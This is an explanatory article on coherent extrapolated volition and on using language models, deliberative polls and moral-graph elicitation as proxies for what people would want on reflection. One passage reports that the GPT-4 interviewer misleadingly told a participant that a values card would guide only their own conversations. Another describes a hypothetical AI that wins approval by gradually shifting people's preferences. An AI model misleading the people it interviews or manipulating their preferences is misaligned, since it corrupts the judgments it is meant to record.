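# Approximating extrapolated volition with language models and structured elicitation

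## What is extrapolated volition?

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were closer to the people they wish to be. The idea comes from theoretical work on safe artificial intelligence (AI), although philosophers had studied similar ideas for decades. Its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a future AI far more intelligent than any human should act on the extrapolated wishes that humans share. He published the proposal through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

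Nobody can compute CEV, or even one person's extrapolated volition. People instead use the output of a growing set of proxy procedures, most of them built on language models.

### Current, informed and extrapolated wishes

The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade, guesses that it would be welcome, and brings it. The person's current wish was for orange juice, but their informed wish was for lemonade, because they would have asked for it had they known what was in the refrigerator.

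Suppose the thirsty person also resolved last month to give up sugar, keeps slipping, and would like to have more self-control. If they had that self-control and could see inside the refrigerator, they would ask for water, and this is their extrapolated wish. Most friends would readily bring the lemonade but hesitate to bring water. Anybody can check the fact that justifies the lemonade, but bringing water requires judging which of two conflicting desires belongs to the person their friend wants to be.

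In Yudkowsky's example, Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. The inference from one to the other is so short that people hardly notice making it and simply say that Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky then made the question harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asking what the program of a well-designed AI should look like. Fred would need years of study to answer, and different possible futures would produce Freds who wrote different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

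### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 definition of CEV begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds further conditions. Knowing more is the simplest condition. In the example of Fred's boxes, we apply it by correcting Fred's false belief and seeing what he then wants.

Thinking faster also includes thinking longer and better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought and no new facts, that person would find and prefer a much simpler method. Arbital's restatement emphasizes arguments. For example, a person who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time.

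The next condition is that we were more the people we wished we were. Here Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. If his hatred faded as he hopes, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This correction is based on Fred's own aspiration, not an outsider's view of murder. Arbital describes it as self-knowledge together with some self-control, and notes that this leaves open which parts of a self ought to control which others.

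The phrase "grown up farther together" refers to people's influence on one another. Moral views develop through argument, example and friendship, so a person extrapolated alone would turn out differently from one extrapolated in company. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to model those interactions, but allowed it to leave out social influences that people would not want to be shaped by.

The last major condition is coherence, meaning that the AI would act only where extrapolated wishes agree. For example, Arbital says that nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips. Wishes about pizza toppings would not agree, so the AI should leave those alone. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, because wishes count for more when people hold them strongly and without self-contradiction. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, confused preference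 of 60%. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open. Under the two closing phrases, people's own wishes should settle which of their desires count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if they would want that.

Yudkowsky named three quantities that affect how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability about which way a person would go. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once it was explained, at medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

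All three weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. If our remote future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, that is a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill present lives with them. Later in the same document, Yudkowsky took these rules out of the core of the proposal because he thought too much built-in caution might prevent people from agreeing on a better procedure. He regarded CEV as a starting point, meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want".

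Arbital adds that the proposal is too complicated for a first attempt at an advanced AI. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the framing as unhelpful because, it argues, people have the morality of their own culture and share no hidden goal for an AI to discover.

### Ideal advisers and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers had long used better-informed versions of people to explain what it is for something to be good for someone. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave an influential account of this kind. In it, A+ is a version of a person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would pick out for A, were A+ about to take A's place. This may differ from what A+ would want for A+, since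 A may badly need information that A+ already has.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids, even knowing how little he likes them. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because the adviser recommends them. Those facts also explain why a fully informed adviser would recommend the fluids. Any adviser that people could build would have less than full information, so it may be mistaken about what is good for Lonnie.

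Railton also saw a measurement problem, because giving a person so much knowledge may disturb their psychology and so change the interests one hoped to observe. Later critics of ideal advisers took this worry much further. He thought one might reach A+ through many small changes of belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, but only if the order of the changes made no difference in the end, which he called a big "if".

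Smith (2004) argues in *Ethics and the A Priori* that an idealised self is plausible as an adviser but not as an example to copy. The philosopher Lee Overton (1996) explained why in a review of the article in which Smith developed the point. My better self stays calm in situations that make me tense, so I may be unable to do what he would do. I should instead ask him what someone as tense as I am ought to do. Similarly, a self with perfect self-control could keep lemonade in the house, but might well tell the person who keeps giving in not to buy any.

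Smith went further and held that idealised selves must all converge on the same desires, since otherwise those desires would be too arbitrary to justify anything. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he also gave reasons to expect this convergence. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) replied that Smith had not adequately justified either claim. Smith eventually gave up his argument for expecting convergence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers who each take full account of the other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian, who judges by total welfare, and the other a contractualist, who judges by principles that people could justify to one another. We could not tell which of them started from better premises without already knowing the moral answer. Smith now argues for shared moral requirements from the nature of agency instead.

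The failure of the older argument matters less to CEV than to Smith's theory, because Yudkowsky's AI needs only partial agreement to act and can leave the remaining disagreements alone. How much agreement there would be is an empirical question.

A third ancestor is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls (1999) describes in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971) as a process of going back and forth between principles and judgments. People are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority. They look for principles that fit their confident judgments, then apply those principles to the doubtful cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either, because even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". They reach reflective equilibrium when their principles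 and judgments match, though a new case or argument may upset it.

The judgments that enter this process are supposed to be considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines these as judgments a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the result. In a broader sense, a considered judgment is the answer a person gives after real information, time and reflection. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a narrow equilibrium, which only tidies up someone's initial opinions, from a wide one, in which the person weighs every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, though nobody could finish doing this.

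*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) warns against reading CEV as a promise that everyone will agree about everything, and likens its repeated reflection to Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. But in reflective equilibrium an argument has no effect until it persuades the person doing the reflecting, whereas in CEV a machine works out what would have persuaded them.

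### Why language models seemed to help

Yudkowsky thought writing an extrapolation procedure by ordinary programming was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". As Arbital points out, even a phrase like "know more" is vague and full of value judgments, so a machine would first have to learn what people mean by it. Language models made learning such meanings look much easier.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers call this first stage of training pre-training. The model can write whole passages by predicting one piece after another. Prompting means giving the finished model text to respond to, such as a question, a set of instructions or an interview transcript, without changing the model's internal settings. Fine-tuning changes those settings by training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

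Many developers also use a reward model, a second model that scores answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual method. People, typically paid raters, compare possible answers and say which they prefer. The reward model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Klingefjord and colleagues object that outsiders can hardly trace how any one comparison affected the result. This training also causes a problem when a researcher uses the language model as a proxy, because the raters' preferences still influence its answers when it is asked to speak for somebody else.

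The hope that a language model could speak for someone else rested on how its training text was produced. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) points out that people wrote most of the text on the web, each in a particular state of mind and with a particular purpose. Its example is an invented encyclopedia whose writers hold conflicting beliefs. A small language model trained on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's short articles generates articles that contradict one another, as the originals do. But each original article has a single writer, and some writers are consistent, so inferring who is writing helps a model predict the article. By extension, a model trained on enough text about a real person might be able to write as that person would.

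When the idea took hold, it was uncertain whether large models work this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several possibilities, including that a model is a simulator with a repertoire of humans or that it is a loose collection of rules of thumb. The idea still had practical appeal because a researcher could describe a person to a model in ordinary English, ask what that person would think after learning certain facts or hearing the best opposing argument, and get a fluent reply in seconds.

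The fluency of a language model's reply is weak evidence that the reply is right. The training text contains many people changing their minds, but nobody who had considered everything relevant, so the model has no examples of such a person's conclusions to learn from. Yudkowsky made the related point that a process can be called a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" without extrapolating anyone's volition, as when it imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

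### Four steps in any approximation

The 2004 proposal leaves its central procedure unspecified. Knowledge of Fred's brain goes in, "something complicated" happens, and an account of his volition comes out. Klingefjord and his co-authors divide the task of aligning AI with human values into eliciting values, reconciling them and training a model on the result. A proxy for extrapolated volition also has to improve on what people first say, which suggests dividing the work into four steps.

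1. Collect a starting point. Yudkowsky imagined a complete readout of a brain, or at least an approximate model of a mind. Working systems make do with survey answers, interviews or records of past choices.
2. Improve it. This step covers new information, longer thought, better arguments and movement towards the person's own ideals. A system may attempt only one of these.
3. Combine people. The designer has to decide whose views count, how strength of feeling matters and what happens to disagreement. A proxy for a single person skips this step.
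4. Read out an answer. The result may be a choice, a ranking, a written statement or a target for training another AI. In Yudkowsky's design it may also be no answer: if the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI stops or calls a programmer instead of guessing.

An ordinary opinion poll collects people's views, combines them and reports the result, but it does not improve the views, however large the sample. Someone who spends a month rethinking a career improves their own views a great deal but does not combine them with anyone else's. Errors carry forward, so if an interviewer misunderstands what a person cares about, later reflection will refine the misunderstanding. A smooth group statement at the end can also hide how little the members agreed.

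### Predicting, helping and extrapolating

The second step can be done with or without the person's involvement. A system that only predicts skips the improvement and guesses what the person would say now. For the thirsty person, the correct prediction is "orange juice", which can be checked by asking them.

A system that helps someone reflect would mention that there is only lemonade, perhaps ask about the resolution to give up sugar, and wait for a reply. Any change of mind is then the person's own, though the system can push them one way by choosing what to mention. Opening the boxes and letting Fred look inside is the same kind of help.

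A system that extrapolates brings the water after deciding, without the person's involvement, which improvements matter and what difference they would make. A language model can do all three jobs, sometimes after only a small change in the prompt, and its answers may look much the same. For example, a paragraph that begins "on reflection, I would want" could report what someone concluded after an hour's thought, or the model could have invented it.

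Yudkowsky advised people not to extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because he thought human guesses about others are too unreliable and the temptation to meddle for someone's own good is too strong. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter between humans. He thought other precautions applied to a superintelligent AI, which could know a mind in detail. A system that has read a two-hour interview is much closer to the position of a person guessing about a friend. Its extrapolation can be checked directly only if the person interviewed later does the learning and thinking that the system skipped.

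## How could an approximation be tested?

Nobody has observed a fully extrapolated volition, so researchers can't check an approximation against one directly. They have to compare it with substitutes: the answer a person gives after longer thought, the shift in opinion at an organised deliberation, a person's later approval or regret, or the agreement between repeated runs of the same system. An approximation can match any of these and still be wrong about what the person would want in the end. Even a person who does the learning and thinking that the system skipped will stop after some hours or weeks, still ignorant of much that might matter.

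### Answers after longer thought

Before today's language models existed, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict people's considered answers in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They asked volunteers how likely various statements were to be true. Careful judgments take a long time to collect, so the team hoped to predict them from many quick answers and fewer slow ones. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes this as part of a larger plan to train fast AI systems to predict human judgments that some other process had first improved.

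In one task, people compared quantities without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. Each person gave a quick answer and could then revise it twice as more time passed. The three periods lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds for the quantities, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the political claims. A "slow" judgment therefore took at most about four minutes for a quantity and eight for a political claim. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

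The team scored each algorithm by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the probability it predicted and the one the person gave at the end. Always predicting 50% produced an error of 0.138 on the quantities and 0.137 on the political claims. The best algorithm reached 0.098 and 0.123. It pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored both the wording and who was answering, so its success didn't come from understanding individuals. An imaginary forecaster who knew the truth and assumed people would state it with full confidence did much worse than the 50% guess, with errors of 0.216 and 0.242, because people were often still unsure or mistaken after their few minutes of thought. A model that gives the right answer may therefore predict poorly what a particular person would conclude.

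Evans and colleagues judged their own dataset unsuitable for further tests. Quick and slow answers were too similar, and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn much from the wording. The questions had correct answers, whereas no fact-checker can settle whether someone should give up a desire for revenge. Giving people a few more minutes on a factual question tests a little of "knew more" and "thought faster", but doesn't test "more the people we wished we were".

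### The no-change baseline

The 2018 results left out a simple no-change baseline, which predicts that each person's slow answer will be the same as their quick one. The algorithms could seldom have made this prediction, because the team hid most of the quick answers paired with the slow answers in the test. When quick and slow answers are similar, this baseline is hard to beat, and any claim to predict reflection has to be compared with it.

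Suppose 100 people answer yes or no to a question, deliberate, and answer again, and 20 of them change their answer. A proxy that repeats everyone's first answer is right about 80 people. A second proxy correctly predicts 10 of the 20 changes but wrongly predicts that 15 other people will change. It is right about 10 of the people who changed their answer and 65 of those who didn't, or 75 in all. The first proxy scores higher overall, yet it contains no information about reflection, since anyone could have written down its predictions before the deliberation was designed.

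The table adds a third proxy, which flips 25 people at random, and shows the scores to expect from it on average.

| Proxy | All 100 people | The 20 who changed | The 80 who did not | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats first answers | 80% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Finds 10 changes, wrongly flips 15 people | 75% | 50% | 81% | 66% |
| Flips 25 people at random | 65% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

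The second proxy identified twice as many of the people who changed their answers as random flipping would. The overall score obscures this because four-fifths of the people didn't change their answers. Scoring only those who did would reward too much flipping, since a proxy that flipped everyone's answer would get 100%. Researchers need to report scores for both groups. The average in the last column doesn't reward repeating every original answer or flipping answers at random.

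Group totals can hide even more. If ten of the 20 people who changed their votes went from yes to no and the other ten from no to yes, the totals would stay the same. A forecast of "no change" would then be right for the group but wrong about a fifth of its members.

### What a deliberative poll measures

People's views after hours of group deliberation are a more informative standard for testing an approximation than their views after minutes of thinking alone. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A deliberative poll is one form of mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which learns about a question and deliberates on it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the results of such polls to judge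 how language models influence their users.

One of the best-known examples, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The organisers recruited 526 registered voters, of whom 523 completed the long weekend. Participants read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, discussed 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before and after, and nobody asked them to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 answered the same questions.

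Some of the shifts were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Republican support for DACA, a programme protecting people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two parties started far apart on 26 of the proposals and that their average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of these, while the control group's averages hardly moved. Participants moved left on average in four policy areas and right on the economy, so the shifts did not all favour one political side.

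Ten months later, much of the change had gone, and compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out". Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not defeat the purpose, because a deliberative poll records what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds, and memories naturally fade. This reply has some force for extrapolated volition too, since forgetting information does not change what people would want if they were well informed. But views would also have reverted if the friendly atmosphere of the weekend had moved participants more than the arguments did, and the follow-up surveys cannot separate the two explanations. Not every effect faded. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls.

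A deliberative poll comes closer to several clauses of the 2004 definition than a timed quiz does, including the one about growing up together, because participants hear from people unlike themselves. But it lasts one weekend, relies on briefing materials that somebody had to choose, and doesn't try to find out what kind of people the participants wish to be.

Other polls show much less movement, which makes the no-change baseline hard to beat. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. A forecast of no change would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran simulated debates with six language models, using agents built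 from the records of real survey respondents. The results missed by 10 to 29 points. Some panel members may have changed their minds even though the average barely moved, but the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can test how well a proxy predicts those changes.

### Why a control group matters

Stanford researchers and the technology company Meta ran two large online polls, on the metaverse in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, and individual answers from both are available. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used these answers in *Beyond Polarization* to measure how much deliberation changed who agreed with whom. For every pair of people, they checked whether the one who favoured a proposal more in the first survey still did in the second. From this they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order and about 0 if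 the second order is unrelated to the first.

In 2022 the typical rank correlation was 0.248 for people who deliberated, meaning that about 62% of pairs kept their order. It was 0.296, or about 65% of pairs, for controls, who only answered the survey twice. In 2023 the correlations were 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for controls. Deliberation changed the order of opinions slightly more than retaking the survey did, in both years and on nearly every question, but most of the change occurred without deliberation.

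Some of the movement also reflects regression to the mean, which a proxy could learn to exploit. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, partly because the first answer was extreme by chance. Goyal and colleagues measured the tendency of high answers to fall and low ones to rise. In 2022 it was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls, and completely random answers would have produced about 0.71. A proxy that predicted only that people with extreme answers would moderate would therefore seem to forecast the effects of deliberation quite well, although nearly the same thing happens to people who do not deliberate.

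### Later endorsement and regret

Instead of comparing answers, a researcher can let events run their course and ask whether the person approves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give this idea a formal definition, which they call reflective endorsement. They write τ for a trajectory, meaning the whole history of an interaction up to a final time T. It includes the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the AI's actions and the way the AI presented things. The person's preferences at the end are θ_T. The cost of a trajectory is then

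J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory when judging it by those final preferences. It is high if they would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. An AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is admissible only if this cost stays within a tolerance, ε_refl.

In the earlier example, the trajectory might be that the thirsty person asked for orange juice and their friend brought water. The obvious revision is that the friend brings lemonade. The person might much prefer the revision that evening, but a month later, free of the sugar habit, they might be grateful for the water. The definition therefore gives opposite results depending on T, and Kanwal and Tran do not say how to choose T. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but they use a fixed end point for simplicity.

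They also leave open how to elicit or infer the dissatisfaction, which parts of the history count as revisable, and how large the tolerance should be. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to long-standing values, but their definition has no rule for combining layers that conflict, such as a craving that makes the person regret the water and a resolution that makes them endorse it. These are most of the hard questions about extrapolation, so the formula is better read as a list of what a test must specify than as a test that someone could already run.

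A deeper difficulty is that the interaction helps shape the person who judges it. An AI that gradually persuaded people to like whatever it did would pass easily. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. Even without manipulation, people often value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, as they note in reviewing earlier experiments. Regret is probably more informative than approval because it occurs despite that tendency.

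### Agreement between repeated runs

The easiest check is to run a proxy several times on the same question and see whether it returns the same answer. If half the runs return yes and half return no, at least half the answers are wrong, assuming that the person's extrapolated volition gives one definite answer. Consistent answers don't show that the proxy is accurate, because a model that always returns its default opinion, whoever the person is, will also be perfectly consistent.

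In the South Korean comparison, all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Someone who saw only the simulations might have taken the agreement among the six models as strong confirmation. In other experiments, Jang and colleagues started simulated discussions with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, the discussions ended in nearly the same place whatever the starting point. The discussions could have converged on a considered judgment, or the model could have moved each one towards its own default answer.

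Variation between runs measures the model's unpredictability. It is easy to mistake for what Yudkowsky called spread, the unpredictability of where a person's reflection would lead. The two could differ greatly for someone whose mind is firmly made up.

### People who disagree with themselves

People answer the same moral question inconsistently, which affects every substitute that relies on their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost always repeated their choice on cases where nearly everybody agreed. On controversial cases, which are the ones for which anybody would want a proxy, they departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time. A proxy that always predicted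 each person's usual choice would therefore match only about 82–90% of their answers on those cases.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range, 6–20%, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Algorithms trained on each person's own choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices cannot show whether these people were working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Distinguishing the two would require asking people for their reasons.

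One common remedy is to divide a proxy's accuracy by people's accuracy at repeating their own answers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports results for simulated persons this way, using answers that participants gave twice, two weeks apart. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a proxy that matches 68% of them scores 85%. This adjustment allows a fairer comparison between people whose answers are stable and people whose answers vary, but the score can exceed 100%. Suppose someone gives their settled answer 90% of the time and slips at random on the rest. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a proxy that always gives the settled answer will match 90% of the time, for an adjusted score of about 110%.

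Inconsistency also affects how to interpret the earlier example, in which 20 of 100 people changed their answer. Suppose that 12 of 100 people in a control group changed their answer when asked twice without deliberating. Then perhaps 12 of the 20 changes had nothing to do with deliberation, and there is no way to tell which 12. The proxy that identified 10 changers may only have picked out people who found the question difficult, since they waver more anyway. Running the proxy on the control group would test this. If it identifies changers equally well there, its success shows that it can predict who wavers, but not how deliberation changes answers. It would also help to ask the question several times before and after deliberation. Someone who says yes four times out of five before, and zero times out of five after, has very probably changed their mind.

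## How does moral-graph elicitation work?

Moral-graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues published in 2024, begins by interviewing people about the reasons for their choices, because a record of the choices alone cannot show those reasons. A language model conducts the interview and condenses the answers into a values card, a short record of what the person attends to when choosing by one of their values. Participants then judge which cards are wiser, and in what circumstances. Their judgments become the arrows of a moral graph, a network of values that developers could use to train an AI.

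The trial used GPT-4 and offered participants three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. The third is about the weapons rioters used on 6 January 2021. Each participant picked a question and told the interviewer what ChatGPT should consider when answering it.

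### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues take their first definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a close friend. They want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner, while intimacy is part of what they cherish about the friendship, so only the second criterion expresses a value.

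Under this definition, people can still answer with a single word, such as "honesty", and mean different things by it. To make the definition more exact, the paper borrows from research on how people search through options. That research treats a choice as a series of small decisions, each of which keeps or discards an option by some criterion, so what people pay attention to reveals their criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues call these criteria attentional policies. A policy is constitutive if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

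The procedure splits honesty into several values, with a different card for each. One person notices whether a statement feels true to them as they say it. Another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand. A third separates fact from speculation and admits the limits of their methods.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, compare this kind of format to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. They prefer it to a ranking of preferences, because a preference for career over relationships looks the same in a ranking whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences for ignorance or addiction, but Edelman and colleagues object that somebody must then decide what counts as full information. Values cards have a similar problem, because somebody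 must decide which criteria are merely instrumental. The 2024 paper itself calls this distinction "a bit vague".

### From a slogan to a card

Most people describe their values as goals, rules or slogans such as "Abortion is murder", rather than in terms of what they attend to. A slogan is a poor guide to someone's values because they may have adopted it under peer pressure, and people can hold the same political position for different reasons. One person might favour organisations without bosses because they want to hear from people who have little power, and another because they think hierarchies are inefficient.

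The interviewer therefore asks about choices the person has made and what they paid attention to at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues expect this to make the results harder to manipulate. People become familiar with a way of paying attention only by using it in their own lives, so a campaign can't spread one in days as it can a slogan.

The model's instructions give it several ways to reach that level of detail. It usually starts by asking what the participant attends to in similar choices. If the participant answers with a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they have no answer, it can ask for a story about a time they lived by the value, or ask about someone they admire and what that person would notice. It then checks that the policies are constitutive and writes a card, which the participant can ask it to change.

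These two cards, slightly reworded, come from the parenting question.

| | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should encourage discipline | ChatGPT should awaken the user's curiosity and help the user awaken other people's |
| What to attend to | Examples of discipline that might inspire the user; people who embody it; ways to instil it; the sense of achievement it brings | Moments when the user's eyes light up; signs of real curiosity; chances to steer the user towards their passions |

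Klingefjord and colleagues consider the title and summary much less important than the policies underneath. Some of the policies suit a human adviser better than a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot see a person's eyes light up in a typed conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ in the same situation.

One interview that the paper prints in full shows how much a card can differ from the participant's first answer. The participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision, the participant recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant. They said they would have had an abortion then, but their faith had since matured and they had changed their mind. In response to further questions, they mentioned other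 people's feelings, the full consequences of an action and guidance from the Bible. The model then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs.

The participant accepted the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide ChatGPT's conversations only with this participant. This was misleading, since the procedure is meant to build a graph for a model that many people share. The participant stated the condition three times, but the card still did not include it when the interview ended.

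The format also excludes hostile aims. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, published a design in August 2023 called *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which gives "making the suckers pay" as an example of what does not count as a value. The interviewer instead looks for a more relatable motive, such as taking control of one's situation, and asks whether the person endorses it. Yudkowsky discounted Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred hoped to stop hating. Here the designers ruled out hostility in advance, so the format, unlike a grammar, settles some moral questions before the interview begins. The participant still has to agree that the card captures what they care about.

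### Merging duplicate cards

Different people often express nearly the same value, so the program keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty. When an interview produces a new card, the program searches the pool for similar ones. It compares only the cards' attentional policies, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then checks whether any of the nearby cards records the same value.

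Two cards match only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and the person behind each card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must also be similarly detailed, and both people would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the standard card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

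Without merging, a hundred people might produce a hundred slightly different cards about curiosity, and few pairs of cards would receive enough votes to compare them. But merging also lets the first person to express a value set its wording for everyone who expresses it later.

### What "wiser" means

The paper defines "wiser" relative to a person and a context. A value v_a is wiser than a value v_b for a person p in a context c if, once p learns to choose by v_a, p no longer needs to choose by v_b in that context.

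This can happen because v_a clarifies what was important about v_b, which Taylor calls an "epistemic gain". Or v_a may balance v_b against other important values, which makes it what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "more comprehensive". Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which sometimes conflict. Respect for the other person might cover both and explain when each should come first.

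A value is not wiser just because someone likes it more. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity could be a gain in wisdom. Both values are meant to bring a sense of achievement, and curiosity might do so more effectively. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment would be what the paper calls a "shift in focus", because the parent would be pursuing a different good. Participants ranked neither of those values above the other.

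People can make such a comparison without settling the foundations of ethics. They only need to judge whether one change was an improvement, just as they can tell that a revised essay is better than the draft without knowing what the perfect essay would be. This is easier than working out what a fully informed adviser would recommend, but it cannot show how much improvement remains.

### Stories about changing values

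People find it hard to apply this definition to two cards alone, so GPT-4 writes a short first-person story about someone who moves from one value to the other. It first groups cards that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it identifies something that both values are really about, what the person has come to understand about the earlier value, and how the earlier attentional policies would change. It then uses these details to write the story.

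In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to follow strict routines and felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to achievement more enjoyably and lastingly.

Each participant reads three stories, which the program selects for their closeness to the participant's own card. Participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. They do not revise their own cards at this stage; the improvement the procedure produces comes from their judgments about invented people. The same model writes both the cards and the argument for each change, so it could easily influence the vote.

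An arrow from one card to another means that participants broadly agreed the move was a gain in wisdom. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the trial, describes the rules for drawing one. The program discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. It also discards an arrow if the answers have high entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. This report lists four possible answers: the person became wiser, became less wise, took up an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant is unsure. If a fraction pᵢ of participants choose answer i, the entropy in bits is

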